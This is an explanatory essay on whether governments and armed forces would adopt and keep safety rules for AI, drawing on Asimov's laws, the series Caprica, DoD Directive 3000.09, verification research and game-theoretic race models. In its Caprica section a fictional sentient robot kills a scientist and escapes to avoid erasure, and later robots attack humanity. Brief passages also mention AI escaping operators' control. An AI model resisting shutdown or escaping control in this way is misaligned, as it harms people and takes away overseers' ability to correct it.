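# Would Governments Adopt Safety Rules for AI? The Arguments from Fiction and from History

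## What it means for a government to adopt a safety rule

A safety rule for artificial intelligence (AI) is meant to prevent serious harm by limiting how people build, test or use an AI system. Researchers have proposed such rules for decades, and some governments have turned a few of them into law or military policy. In much of the technical literature, researchers study whether the rules would work. A separate question is whether states and their armed forces would accept the rules for their own AI, and keep following them when that means giving something up. Engineering results cannot settle this question because it requires a prediction about political behaviour.

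Whether governments would adopt safety rules matters because a safety method protects nobody from a state that doesn't use it. Suppose engineers found a dependable way to stop armed drones from firing on civilians. If an army bought drones without the feature, or switched it off early in a war, civilians would be no safer than before.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a plan for building benevolent machines, Yudkowsky (2001) expected safety to take less than a tenth of the programming effort needed for the rest of an AI project, so a developer who skipped it would gain little. He made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI requires. Brute-force methods would then be enough to produce AI, safety would become the largest part of the work, and a project that "cheated" by skipping it would finish first. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive such a race among ten leading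 projects, but not among a hundred.

### Four steps, from endorsement to compliance

Adopting a safety rule can mean any of four steps, which people often conflate but which can come years apart. First, a government endorses the rule when its ministers or diplomats back it in public, which is easy to do. Second, it makes the rule law or policy by ratifying a treaty, passing a statute or issuing a directive to its own staff. Third, somebody has to put in place the means to carry the rule out, such as test ranges, trained operators, inspectors and an official with the authority to refuse. Fourth, the government keeps the rule even when a war or a rival makes breaking it attractive.

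A government adopts a rule when it formally accepts it by signature, law or directive. Compliance means behaviour that matches an adopted rule, whatever the reason for that behaviour, so an army that owns no armed drones complies with a ban on them without effort.

A government can adopt a safety rule and later break it, as an invented case illustrates. The foreign minister of a small republic endorses the principle that a human officer must approve every drone strike, and parliament passes it into law. The army trains the officers and installs their screens. Two years later a neighbour invades and jams the radio link between the officers and the drones, so the general staff has the drones reprogrammed to fire without approval. Parliament never repeals the law, so a researcher counting AI laws around the world would still list the republic as a success.

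Real cases are harder to interpret. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks, described it as the world's first policy on such weapons. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some categories are exempt, such as supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming fire.

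In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The outlet saw two possible explanations: either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to trigger the review, or officials had waived it. Some programme managers may also have avoided proposing weapons that the directive would have allowed. A writer in Lawfare noted that many people inside and outside the department believed the directive banned certain kinds of weapon, when it only adds a layer of scrutiny. The absence of reviews is consistent with all three explanations, so it cannot show whether the review requirement restrained anybody.

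The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A Deputy Secretary who did so in wartime would be complying with the directive, even though the weapon would be fielded without the review. Whether a government has kept a rule like this therefore depends partly on which exceptions its drafters allowed for emergencies.

### Rules for others and rules for oneself

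Governments impose some safety rules on companies and accept others for their own forces and agencies. When a government regulates a company, the regulator and the courts are independent of the company and can punish it. But when a defence ministry limits its own weapons, the same government writes and interprets the rule, investigates breaches and grants exceptions. A government's strict law on commercial AI is therefore weak evidence that it would restrain its own army.

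A single safety rule can restrict companies while exempting the state. In 2010 two British research councils brought together a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to draft guidance for people who make and use robots. The guidance, later formally published as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), opens with a rule that nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, "except in the interests of national security". That exception leaves the state's own killing machines outside the rule. In its commentary, the group accepted that the rule would limit what companies could sell, but called it essential if civil society was to accept robots as safe. *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill* (Sharkey, 2017) attacks the principle on ethical and legal grounds, focusing on security and armed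 conflict.

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense, but it covers a weapon's whole life, from design to use. The department excluded mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities from it.

Companies also sometimes try to set rules for governments through contracts. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that its contracts with the Pentagon should never cover mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?*, that demand led to a bitter dispute with the US government.

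### Rules in machines and rules on their users

The best-known safety rules for machines come from fiction. In a short story of 1942 Isaac Asimov introduced the Three Laws of Robotics, which his fictional engineers build into every robot. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, sets them out:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
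2. A robot must obey orders from human beings, "except where such orders would conflict with the First Law".
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as doing so does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Asimov later placed a "Zeroth Law" above the others, which extends the First Law's protection of individuals to humanity as a whole. Chesterman (2023) credits Asimov with a new kind of robot story, in which robots are industrial products and the laws are their safety device. Earlier stories portrayed robots as threats or victims.

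Some of Singer's objections to using the laws in real life were technical. Rodney Brooks of the robot maker iRobot said that he could not build the laws into his machines, and another roboticist asked how anyone could program a rule written in English. These objections are weaker now that language models take instructions in English, and the Open Forum article proposes asking every developer to build rules inspired by Asimov into its models. Singer's other objection, which better software does not answer, was that customers did not want robots that followed the laws. Armed forces paid for much of robotics research, and they wanted robots that could kill, would not take orders from just anyone and had no concern for their own survival.

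Singer also recalls an Asimov story in which robots obey the laws and still commit genocide, because they recognise only one group of people as human. So whoever defines the terms of a built-in rule controls what it forbids.

Friendly AI, an older name for AI designed to be reliably benevolent towards people, is a more ambitious version of the same approach. Yudkowsky used the term for AI systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Such a system would have to recognise the friendly course in situations its programmers never foresaw, rather than work from a short list of prohibitions. Some of those situations would be hard, such as when a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for a lethal injection.

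Other writers put the duty on people. Boden and colleagues rejected Asimov's laws mainly because the laws treat robots as if they were persons, when the humans who design and use robots "must be the actual subjects of any law". Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explains that the group meant its first three principles to correct Asimov's laws. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, rewrote the First Law to forbid a human to deploy a robot unless the people and the machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Two rules of this kind recur in military debates: a person must approve each strike, and engineers must test a system before soldiers use it.

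In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. This limit is built into the weapon, but only because a rule for officials governs what they buy.

Neither kind removes the need for a willing government. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has classifiers, which are programs that screen what a model is doing and can block it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who spoke to The Verge about the company's work for the Pentagon. According to that source, the classifiers could not confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack, and would not be allowed to block anything the government had judged legal.

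### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

Many of the hardest cases involve autonomous weapons, and much of the argument is about how to define them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use versions of the same definition: a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. This definition covers ordinary equipment that armies have owned for decades. Yet the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement as a critical gap.

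Both accounts can be right, because similar wording still leaves room to dispute which systems it covers. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons meet more than one of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode. Under Directive 3000.09, a missile that homes in on a particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous. If the operator specifies only a model of tank and leaves the missile to find one, the missile counts as autonomous because no human has selected the target. A government may therefore be able to avoid a rule on autonomous weapons by classifying the weapon differently.

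The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to other weapons. This law, also called international humanitarian law, is the body of treaties and customs that limits how armed conflict is fought, for instance by forbidding attacks aimed at civilians. The Pentagon requires a legal review of each autonomous weapon system. The ICRC (2026) wants states to also agree on new legally binding prohibitions and restrictions, because a person who activates such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where, which makes the existing law harder to obey.

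### Voluntary rules, binding rules and verification

A binding rule is a treaty or law that creates a legal duty, whether or not anyone enforces it. A voluntary rule is a declaration, code or policy that carries no legal penalty for breach. Governments can sign voluntary rules quickly, but binding ones take longer. For example, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. An internal directive fits neither category neatly. Officers must follow it as an order, but other countries have no legal claim under it, and the ministry that wrote it can change it.

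Neither label tells a rival what is actually happening inside another state's laboratories and bases. For that it needs verification, the means by which others can find out whether a state is complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it as any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to the agreement, usually because it would expose a violation. (Weapons engineers use the same word for checking that a system meets its specification, which is a form of testing.)

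*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two rely on monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get around the hardware methods until researchers solve a list of open problems. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful, because inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

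The methods Baker and colleagues describe have two limitations for military AI. They cover uses of thousands of chips over several months, so they would not reveal whether an officer approved a particular drone strike. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state can pass every technical check and remain dangerous if the negotiators chose a technical limit that does not correspond to the real risk.

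### Where the two sides part

Sceptics expect governments to refuse safety rules, or to drop them once they become inconvenient. World of Weird Things' *so much for the three laws of robotics…* (2009) argues that defence agencies, which fund a good deal of AI research, want an advantage in battle and have no reason to spend decades and billions on "a digital version of Gandhi". Other sceptics cite fiction, such as the television series *Caprica*, in which a government buys robot soldiers that later turn on humanity, and real cases of states that broke rules they had accepted.

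The opposing view is that governments could adopt safety rules out of self-interest. Commanders have little use for a weapon they cannot control, and even rivals may accept limits when they face the same disaster. Baker and colleagues cite cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but add that states might cooperate on AI only if they can verify each other's compliance.

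The disagreement is over three points, one of which is whether stories are evidence at all. Sceptics who cite *Caprica* rely on fictional evidence, meaning they use an invented story to support a claim about the real world, even though a scriptwriter can make a government do anything.

Another question is whether past breaches predict future ones. States have broken rules, but breaches make news more often than compliance does. A list of scandals may therefore be distorted by a selection effect, which occurs when cases get noticed because of how they turned out.

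The last question is whether rules for AI resemble the rules that states have kept. If states kept those rules because the weapons were easy to inspect or of little use in battle, the record gives less reason to think they would keep rules on software that an army can alter in secret and expects to win with.

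## The argument from Caprica and from military robots that governments would refuse

The argument that governments would refuse safety rules combines a story about a defence contract in the television series Caprica with evidence of what armed forces were buying when the series aired. Some of the people who supplied that evidence worked close to the subject, including the series' science adviser.

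### The defence contract in *Caprica*

*Caprica* ran for a single season in 2010 before the Syfy channel cancelled it over low ratings. It is set 58 years before *Battlestar Galactica*, an earlier series about the survivors of a robot attack, and shows how people came to build the robots, called Cylons.

Two companies are competing to supply robot soldiers to the government of Caprica, the leading planet of the twelve that humans have settled. Daniel Graystone, who runs one of the companies, is grieving for his daughter Zoe, who died when a suicide bomber blew up a train. He discovers that Zoe had made a sentient digital copy of herself, which survives in a virtual nightclub. He also needs a better processor for his robot, and his competitor Tomas Vergis has one. Daniel asks a lawyer with family ties to organised crime to have it stolen, and two of Vergis's employees die in the theft. The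 stolen chip lets Daniel complete the robot. He then tries to load the copy of Zoe into the robot and believes he has lost her. Only Zoe's best friend knows that the copy is alive inside it.

According to Battlestar Wiki, an encyclopaedia written by fans, Daniel demonstrates the robot to the defence minister, Joan Leyte, and the government orders 100,000. The minister has seen that the robot fights well. The design did not call for a sentient robot, and nobody in the ministry knows that the prototype contains a copy of a teenage girl.

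Daniel treats the robots as tools. When he is about to lose control of his company, he presents the prototype to the board as the first of a new workforce and orders it to maim itself to make the point. FlickFilosopher's *‘Caprica’ blogging* quotes his promise that such a worker "won't have rights or objections or complaints", even as he insists that it is intelligent and has feelings. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Times (2010) wondered whether people in other universes had no films about this sort of thing.

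Daniel has only one working processor and cannot copy it, so the order runs late. In Battlestar Wiki's *End of Line*, Colonel Sasha Patel of Military Procurement visits his laboratory, lets him know that she has learned of the stolen technology, and moves the deadline for all 100,000 robots to the following week. Accounts of her motive differ. Battlestar Wiki mentions the risk of political embarrassment, while Green, in *End Of Line*, describes early delivery as the ministry's condition for overlooking the theft. In The A.V. Club's *Caprica*, the officials no longer believe that Daniel can reproduce the chip and want him to stop stalling. Whatever her motive, Patel asks for the robots about three weeks sooner after learning that they depend on a violent theft.

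Philomon, a scientist in the laboratory, wants several weeks to profile the prototype's odd behaviour. Daniel, facing the new deadline, orders him to erase the machine instead, saying it is "definitely not a person". To avoid erasure, the copy of Zoe asks Philomon for help, kills him when he raises the alarm, and escapes in a van, which she drives into an army roadblock. The military leadership decides that Daniel's company cannot manage the project. Patel gives control of it to Vergis, who starts mass production.

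SFRA Review's *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica* (2025) describes how, by the time of *Battlestar Galactica*, the robots' successors use a religious code of ethics to justify a surprise attack that kills almost the entire human race.

Patel is the useful character for a sceptic. She has good reasons to slow down, since her supplier stole the key component and cannot reproduce it. Even after a robot kills a scientist, the ministry changes the supplier and keeps the order. But nobody in these scenes proposes a safety rule, so Patel never refuses one. Philomon wanted to preserve the robot's abilities in the copies, and was not checking whether it was safe. A deadline prevents a closer look at the weapon without any official having to decide against it, which is less deliberate than refusal.

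*Caprica* shows little else about how governments behave. Plain Blog About Politics' *Monday Movie Post* (2011) pointed out that it features the police and a few allusions to the military, but otherwise "very little in the way of the government" and no politicians. In a later episode, a crime boss violates the government contract by smuggling robots off the planet and selling them to the highest bidder.

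Few writers, if any, seem to use *Caprica* to predict what real governments would do. Viewers mostly took other lessons from it. FlickFilosopher compared the treatment of the robots with the bigotry that Capricans show towards people from another planet, and SFRA Review compared the robots' later conduct with that of colonial regimes. Writers who predict that governments would build dangerous AI tend to cite the Pentagon's spending or the Manhattan Project. A full version of the sceptical argument therefore has to combine the story with that evidence.

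### What armed forces were paying for

Singer argued in May 2009, eight months before *Caprica* premiered on television, that armies want the opposite of Asimov's laws. He wrote that harming humans is "the very point" of arming a Reaper drone with a Hellfire missile, and that a robot that obeyed any human would obey Osama bin Laden.

Singer still wanted rules for the people behind the machines. He asked what code of ethics a young roboticist could turn to and who should get to use such systems. Whether only the military should have Predator drones was unsettled, but the US Department of Homeland Security was already flying six of them for border security, and many local police departments were considering buying their own drones. This is evidence that agencies will adopt a technology before anyone has settled the rules for it, not that they will reject rules proposed to them.

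In the December 2009 post on World of Weird Things, Greg Fish based his argument on who would fund AI. Software needs a sponsor with a particular task in mind, and he thought the sponsor with enough money for AI was DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which was already involved in IBM's attempts to model the brain. DARPA's task was military, and an army fighting in a large city collects more data than its staff can sort, so a machine that picks out what matters would be a great advantage. Fish saw no comparable customer for a benevolent machine. He predicted that the first thinking machines to tackle real-world problems would be built to do harm efficiently.

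Part of that forecast has turned out to be wrong. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic built the leading AI models, and they sell them to the public as well as to governments. A company with millions of customers has a commercial reason to pay for the good behaviour that Fish thought nobody would fund. Sceptics can answer that private ownership may not last. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a forum essay, predicts that the US military would at some point confiscate an advanced project from a company such as Google, unless the military was already ahead in secret. That is a guess about a future emergency, whereas Fish could at least cite grants that DARPA was making at the time.

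Malcolm MacIver, the science adviser to *Caprica*, published *Malcolm MacIver on War with the Cylons* as a guest post on a physicist's blog in April 2010. He was an engineering professor whose laboratory received money from a US military research agency. He reported that the US military had gone from almost no unmanned robots in 2001 to more than ten thousand, and was buying them ever faster. He also wrote that iRobot's radio commercials in Washington were clearly aimed at military listeners. He called unmanned robots "the gateway technology to autonomous robots".

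MacIver expected a gradual change. A person still made the final decision to kill, but machines were processing more and more of the information that person relied on. If so, an army could keep and obey a rule requiring human approval while the approval came to mean less and less. This is a subtler threat to safety rules than anything in *Caprica*. The growth in robot numbers makes it plausible, but does not by itself show that armies will hand over decisions.

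In March 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan answered a challenge from Yudkowsky to say which step he denied in the case for worrying about unfriendly AI. Caplan replied that AI's not being automatically nice was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is. He found it plausible that AI systems might be dangerously un-nice, but only because "many governments will create un-nice AIs on purpose".

Caplan accepted the sceptics' forecast but was not alarmed by it. He thought un-nice AI would be no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A greater role for AI even made him a little less worried, because human error and passion had played such a large part in nuclear politics.

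His calm makes sense only if an un-nice AI is un-nice only to the people its government chose. Readers of his post questioned that assumption. One noted that every large computer program ever written has had bugs, and that programmers normally repair the damage by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which nobody could do for the world. A government that deliberately built a ruthless AI might accidentally make it ruthless towards its owners too, which is roughly what happens to the governments in *Battlestar Galactica*.

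*Snowdenizing UFAI* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"), a forum post prompted by Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency, predicts that a government AI project would probably ignore and suppress employees' warnings of danger, as hierarchies do. The post proposes that researchers publicly pledge to expose unsafe projects, so that no manager could be sure of their silence. Other forum members doubted that this would work. One expected the government to hire people who had not signed the pledge, leaving its project with fewer staff who cared about safety.

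The same post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 described discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. This discussion is the sceptics' closest thing to testimony from soldiers, but it was about giving up advanced AI entirely, a far greater sacrifice than testing it or keeping a person in charge of it.

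### The argument in numbered premises

Put together, the story and the real-world claims yield the following argument.

1. Armed forces will be major buyers of advanced AI, and governments will take it from private companies if they have to. (The buying rests on procurement. The taking is a forecast.)
2. Armed forces want AI that can harm an enemy, so they will not pay for AI that is benevolent towards everyone. (Procurement.)
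3. Armies that own thousands of remotely controlled robots will leave more and more decisions to the machines. (Procurement, for the number of robots. The rest is a forecast.)
4. When a safety rule would delay or weaken a weapon, officials will choose the weapon. (Fiction, in the form of Patel's deadline, and history, in the form of rules that states accepted and then broke.)
5. Officials will override employees who warn them. (History, though *Snowdenizing UFAI* relies on a general view of bureaucracies and gives no case of a suppressed warning about AI.)
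6. Therefore governments will refuse safety rules for their own AI, or adopt them and drop them when they become costly.

The procurement evidence is the strongest part of the argument, but it supports only the claims about what armies want to own. An army could buy ten thousand lethal robots and still accept a rule that engineers must test each model before soldiers use it. To conclude that governments would refuse such rules, a sceptic must also show that officials will sacrifice a rule to get a weapon. Singer, Fish and MacIver offer little evidence for that claim, so it depends on Patel and on past breaches of other rules. If a story cannot support a conclusion about real governments, those past breaches are the only evidence left for it.

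The argument does not use the extermination of humanity, the most memorable part of the plot, as a premise. The extermination illustrates what might follow if governments refused safety rules, but it has no bearing on whether they would refuse them, since Patel would have behaved the same way if the robots had stayed obedient for ever.

### Weapons that kill and still obey rules

A hand grenade is made to kill people, but it has a pin so that it does not kill the soldier carrying it. Asimov's First Law would forbid the grenade altogether, while a rule requiring the pin makes it a better weapon. An army's refusal of the First Law is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat other safety rules.

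This confusion arises easily because people still often use Asimov's laws to talk about AI. LIRNEasia's *Are Monsters Real?* (2026) compares today's language models, some of them under government contract, to Speedy, the robot in Asimov's 1942 story that circles a pool of selenium when the laws fail to work as intended. Someone who treats the Three Laws as the model for a safety rule will naturally conclude that an army that rejects them also rejects safety.

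Truthout's *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics* makes this argument as satire. It rewrites the laws to replace protection with killing in the First Law, warns that such robots might turn on their masters, and adds that human members of the US military already follow much the same laws. But the comparison with soldiers weakens the argument, because armies train soldiers to kill and also forbid them to shoot prisoners, and punish some of those who do. Soldiers sometimes break these rules, but armies have adopted them despite their lethal purpose.

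In one of Singer's own examples, an army would want a safety rule. If it does not want bin Laden to command its robots, it needs a dependable way to restrict who can give them orders. It would be rejecting Asimov's rule that robots obey any human in favour of a stricter one.

Some weapons already have limits built in. One reader of MacIver's post described Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles. Once the crew switches on its automatic mode, it finds and chooses targets without a person, attacking whatever it classifies as a threat. It holds fire on everything else, and according to the reader the crew cannot force it to shoot in that mode. This restriction depends on correct classification, so a gun that mistook an airliner for a missile would fire on it.

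MacIver himself later suggested safety rules for war robots. In a comment below his post, he predicted that somebody would mass-produce a robotic equivalent of the AK-47 rifle and sell it to anyone who could pay, and that it would be hard to tell who was behind an attack. He also noted that the treaties on war rest on the assumption that the person who decides to fire, the sensor and the gun are all in one place, which is untrue of a drone flown from another continent. Yet he thought mistakes might become damaging enough to lead to an international body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Each robot would have to carry a black box that recorded all its data before a fault, so that engineers could correct the cause, but this rule would not make the robots any less lethal.

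Military engineering has a longer tradition of this kind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) refers to long-established principles of safety engineering under which many AI systems would count as too unsafe and insecure for military use. DARPA has a programme named ASIMOV that studies whether autonomous weapons can meet human ethical norms, and it reports that the programme's manager does not know whether this is possible. The New Republic put the programme's budget at $5 million, followed by $22 million for 2025.

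Sceptics can accept all these examples and still argue that an army can have a safety rule for decades, then relax it for the technology that most needs it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* contends that shifting thresholds for acceptable risk are weakening the old engineering principles as AI enters military systems, whether or not anyone intends it. Patel does something similar in fiction when she leaves the contract unchanged but sets a deadline that leaves no time to study the prototype.

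Whether a government would adopt a safety rule also depends on whom the rule protects. In the discussion under *Snowdenizing UFAI*, one participant challenged the claim that government projects ignore warnings. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists had investigated rather thoroughly whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The participant expected the builders of an AI to check carefully that switching it on would go well for themselves, but less carefully that it would go well for people outside their group. Another participant asked how high the calculated risk of igniting the atmosphere would have had to be for the government to halt the project. The person who replied guessed between 1 and 10 per cent and called that "insanely high".

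The Manhattan Project example supports a more limited prediction than the sceptics' original one. An army benefits from rules that keep its weapons from attacking its own side, and an AI that escaped its operators' control would endanger them as well as everyone else. A rule that an officer must approve each strike mostly protects people on the other side, and it slows the army down. If real officials choose as Patel does, they will give up the officer's approval long before the off switch.

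## Why rivalry and secrecy push states away from safety rules

The cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point expected the US military to keep developing advanced AI because a foreign power would otherwise build it first. Unlike the argument from *Caprica*, this one doesn't assume that officials are reckless. A government may decide to break a safety rule even if it would prefer that every state keep it.

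### How the incentives build on each other

Safety rules take time or reduce capability, since waiting for an officer's approval slows an army down and testing delays its weapons. A government with no rivals could weigh these drawbacks against the accidents that the rule prevents, but one with a rival must also consider the risk of falling behind. Baker and colleagues describe lobbyists warning the US Congress that strict safety rules would give America's lead in AI to China, and the Chinese government retreating from its own stricter proposals for fear of failing to develop.

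A government might accept the loss if its rival did too, but the rival might only pretend to. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence is hard to gain with software. A satellite can photograph a warship under construction, but a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look identical to one that doesn't.

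If a government can't see into its rival's bases, the rival probably can't see into the government's bases either. The government could therefore sign a safety rule, break it in secret and gain an advantage without provoking a response. The rival's officials can work this out too, so they have reason to be suspicious before anyone has cheated.

### Two states and one rule

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when these pressures are strong enough to break a rule. Suppose two equally strong states have adopted a safety rule for military AI. The numbers here are invented. Each state scores 0 while both keep the rule. If only one drops it, that state gains 6 from faster and more capable weapons, and the other loses 14. If both drop it, neither gets an advantage. Each state that drops the rule also adds a probability p of an accident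 in which each state loses 100. Each state's expected loss from accidents is therefore 100p if one drops the rule and 200p if both do.

| One state's expected score | p = 0.03 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It drops the rule, its rival keeps it | 3 | −4 | −14 |
| It keeps the rule, its rival drops it | −17 | −24 | −34 |
| Both drop the rule | −6 | −20 | −40 |

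If the rival keeps the rule, a state gets 0 by keeping it too and 6 − 100p by dropping it, so dropping is better only if p is below 0.06. If the rival drops the rule, the state gets −14 − 100p by keeping it and −200p by dropping it, so dropping is better if p is below 0.14.

So when p is below 0.06, each state does better by dropping the rule, whatever the other does. At p = 0.03, both drop the rule and end up with −6, although both would have had 0 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither government has miscalculated, and a promise to keep the rule would not help, since each would still gain by breaking it.

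When p is between 0.06 and 0.14, each state does best by copying the other, which game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Whether both keep the rule or both drop it, neither gains by changing course alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. At p = 0.10, a state should keep the rule if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At p = 0.07, it would have to be nearly 90 per cent sure.

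Above 0.14, a state always does better to keep the rule, even if its rival has dropped it. The extra accident risk from breaking the rule too would outweigh the 14 points the state loses by falling behind.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar game in which players decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Each player who goes ahead gains 1 and causes expected damage of r to both players. At r = 3/4 the players face a prisoner's dilemma, but at r = 3/2 a player who goes ahead loses more than it gains, so neither has a reason to start.

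Conitzer also considers the possibility that AI of this kind either always ends in disaster or never does, in which case a second project adds no danger. In the game with two states, this assumption would remove the range in which keeping the rule is always better, because once the rival has dropped the rule, a state faces the danger anyway and might as well take the military benefit. Conitzer compares the states to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable, each of whom lights candles because the other does. He thinks the tenants could probably get into this position only by habit, having started with candles too small to burn the house down, and that they should be able to agree to stop.

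### How reliable detection has to be

Suppose the rival discovers a lone breach with probability q and then drops the rule too, early enough to cancel the advantage. At p = 0.03, the state that broke the rule scores 3 if the rival doesn't notice and −6 if it does, for an average of 3 − 9q. A state that keeps the rule when its rival does too scores 0, so keeping it is the better choice if q is above one third. The threat of retaliation is credible because a rival that discovers the breach scores −6 by dropping the rule and −17 by keeping it.

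Detection can therefore deter breaches even if it misses many of them. It turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where a state does best by keeping the rule as long as it expects its rival to keep it. States still need to trust each other, because a state that expects its rival to break the rule does better by breaking it too.

The less likely an accident is, the more reliable detection must be. At p = 0.01, q has to exceed about 71 per cent. At p = 0, even certain detection is not enough, because a state that gets caught is merely level with its rival again. Something else would have to deter it, such as sanctions or the harm its own civilians would suffer if the rival's drones also stopped waiting for approval.

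### A race in which safety slows the leader

Governments can also weaken precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

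Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

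With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the risk is 80 per cent. With two teams and half as much enmity, both choose complete safety. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skimping on precautions then does less to make up for a lack of skill.

Surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, it rises from one half to two thirds, whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everybody's. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when a rival is close behind. Inspections meant to save safety rules could therefore make the race more dangerous if they confirmed that both states were keeping a rule but also revealed that the states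 were nearly level.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI decides the contest, only the winner's precautions matter, and each team chooses its safety level without any agreement with the others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium. They leave out the possibility of a disaster much worse than losing to a hated rival. That possibility matters a great deal to the case for restraint.

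Some experimental evidence suggests that competition erodes caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. In the game, unsafe play brings a higher payoff in every round but builds up a risk of losing everything. By the game's formulas, two players who are always unsafe do better than two who are always safe until that risk passes about 13 per cent. The experiment is evidence of how players respond to such incentives, but it cannot show that real governments face the same ones.

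### Inspections that reveal too much

States seldom welcome inspectors, even though a one-in-three chance of detection can sometimes protect a rule. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating cannot be the whole reason, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In their model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections had no side effects, however tempting it was to cheat.

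People who inspect a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A deal must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could gain by attacking or by building weapons that exploit what it learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If deterring cheating takes more openness than a state can safely allow, no deal is possible unless each side can monitor the weapon from outside, with spies or satellites.

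The same problem can arise in the two-state game. At p = 0.03, each state is 6 points better off if both keep the rule than if both drop it. Either state would refuse inspections if it expected the resulting military exposure to leave it more than 6 points worse off, even if the inspections raised q well above one third.

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes after sanctions ended, so fear of a coup may not have been its only motive.

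Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to verify that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which each navy's spies could count. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that the superpowers could monitor without each other's help.

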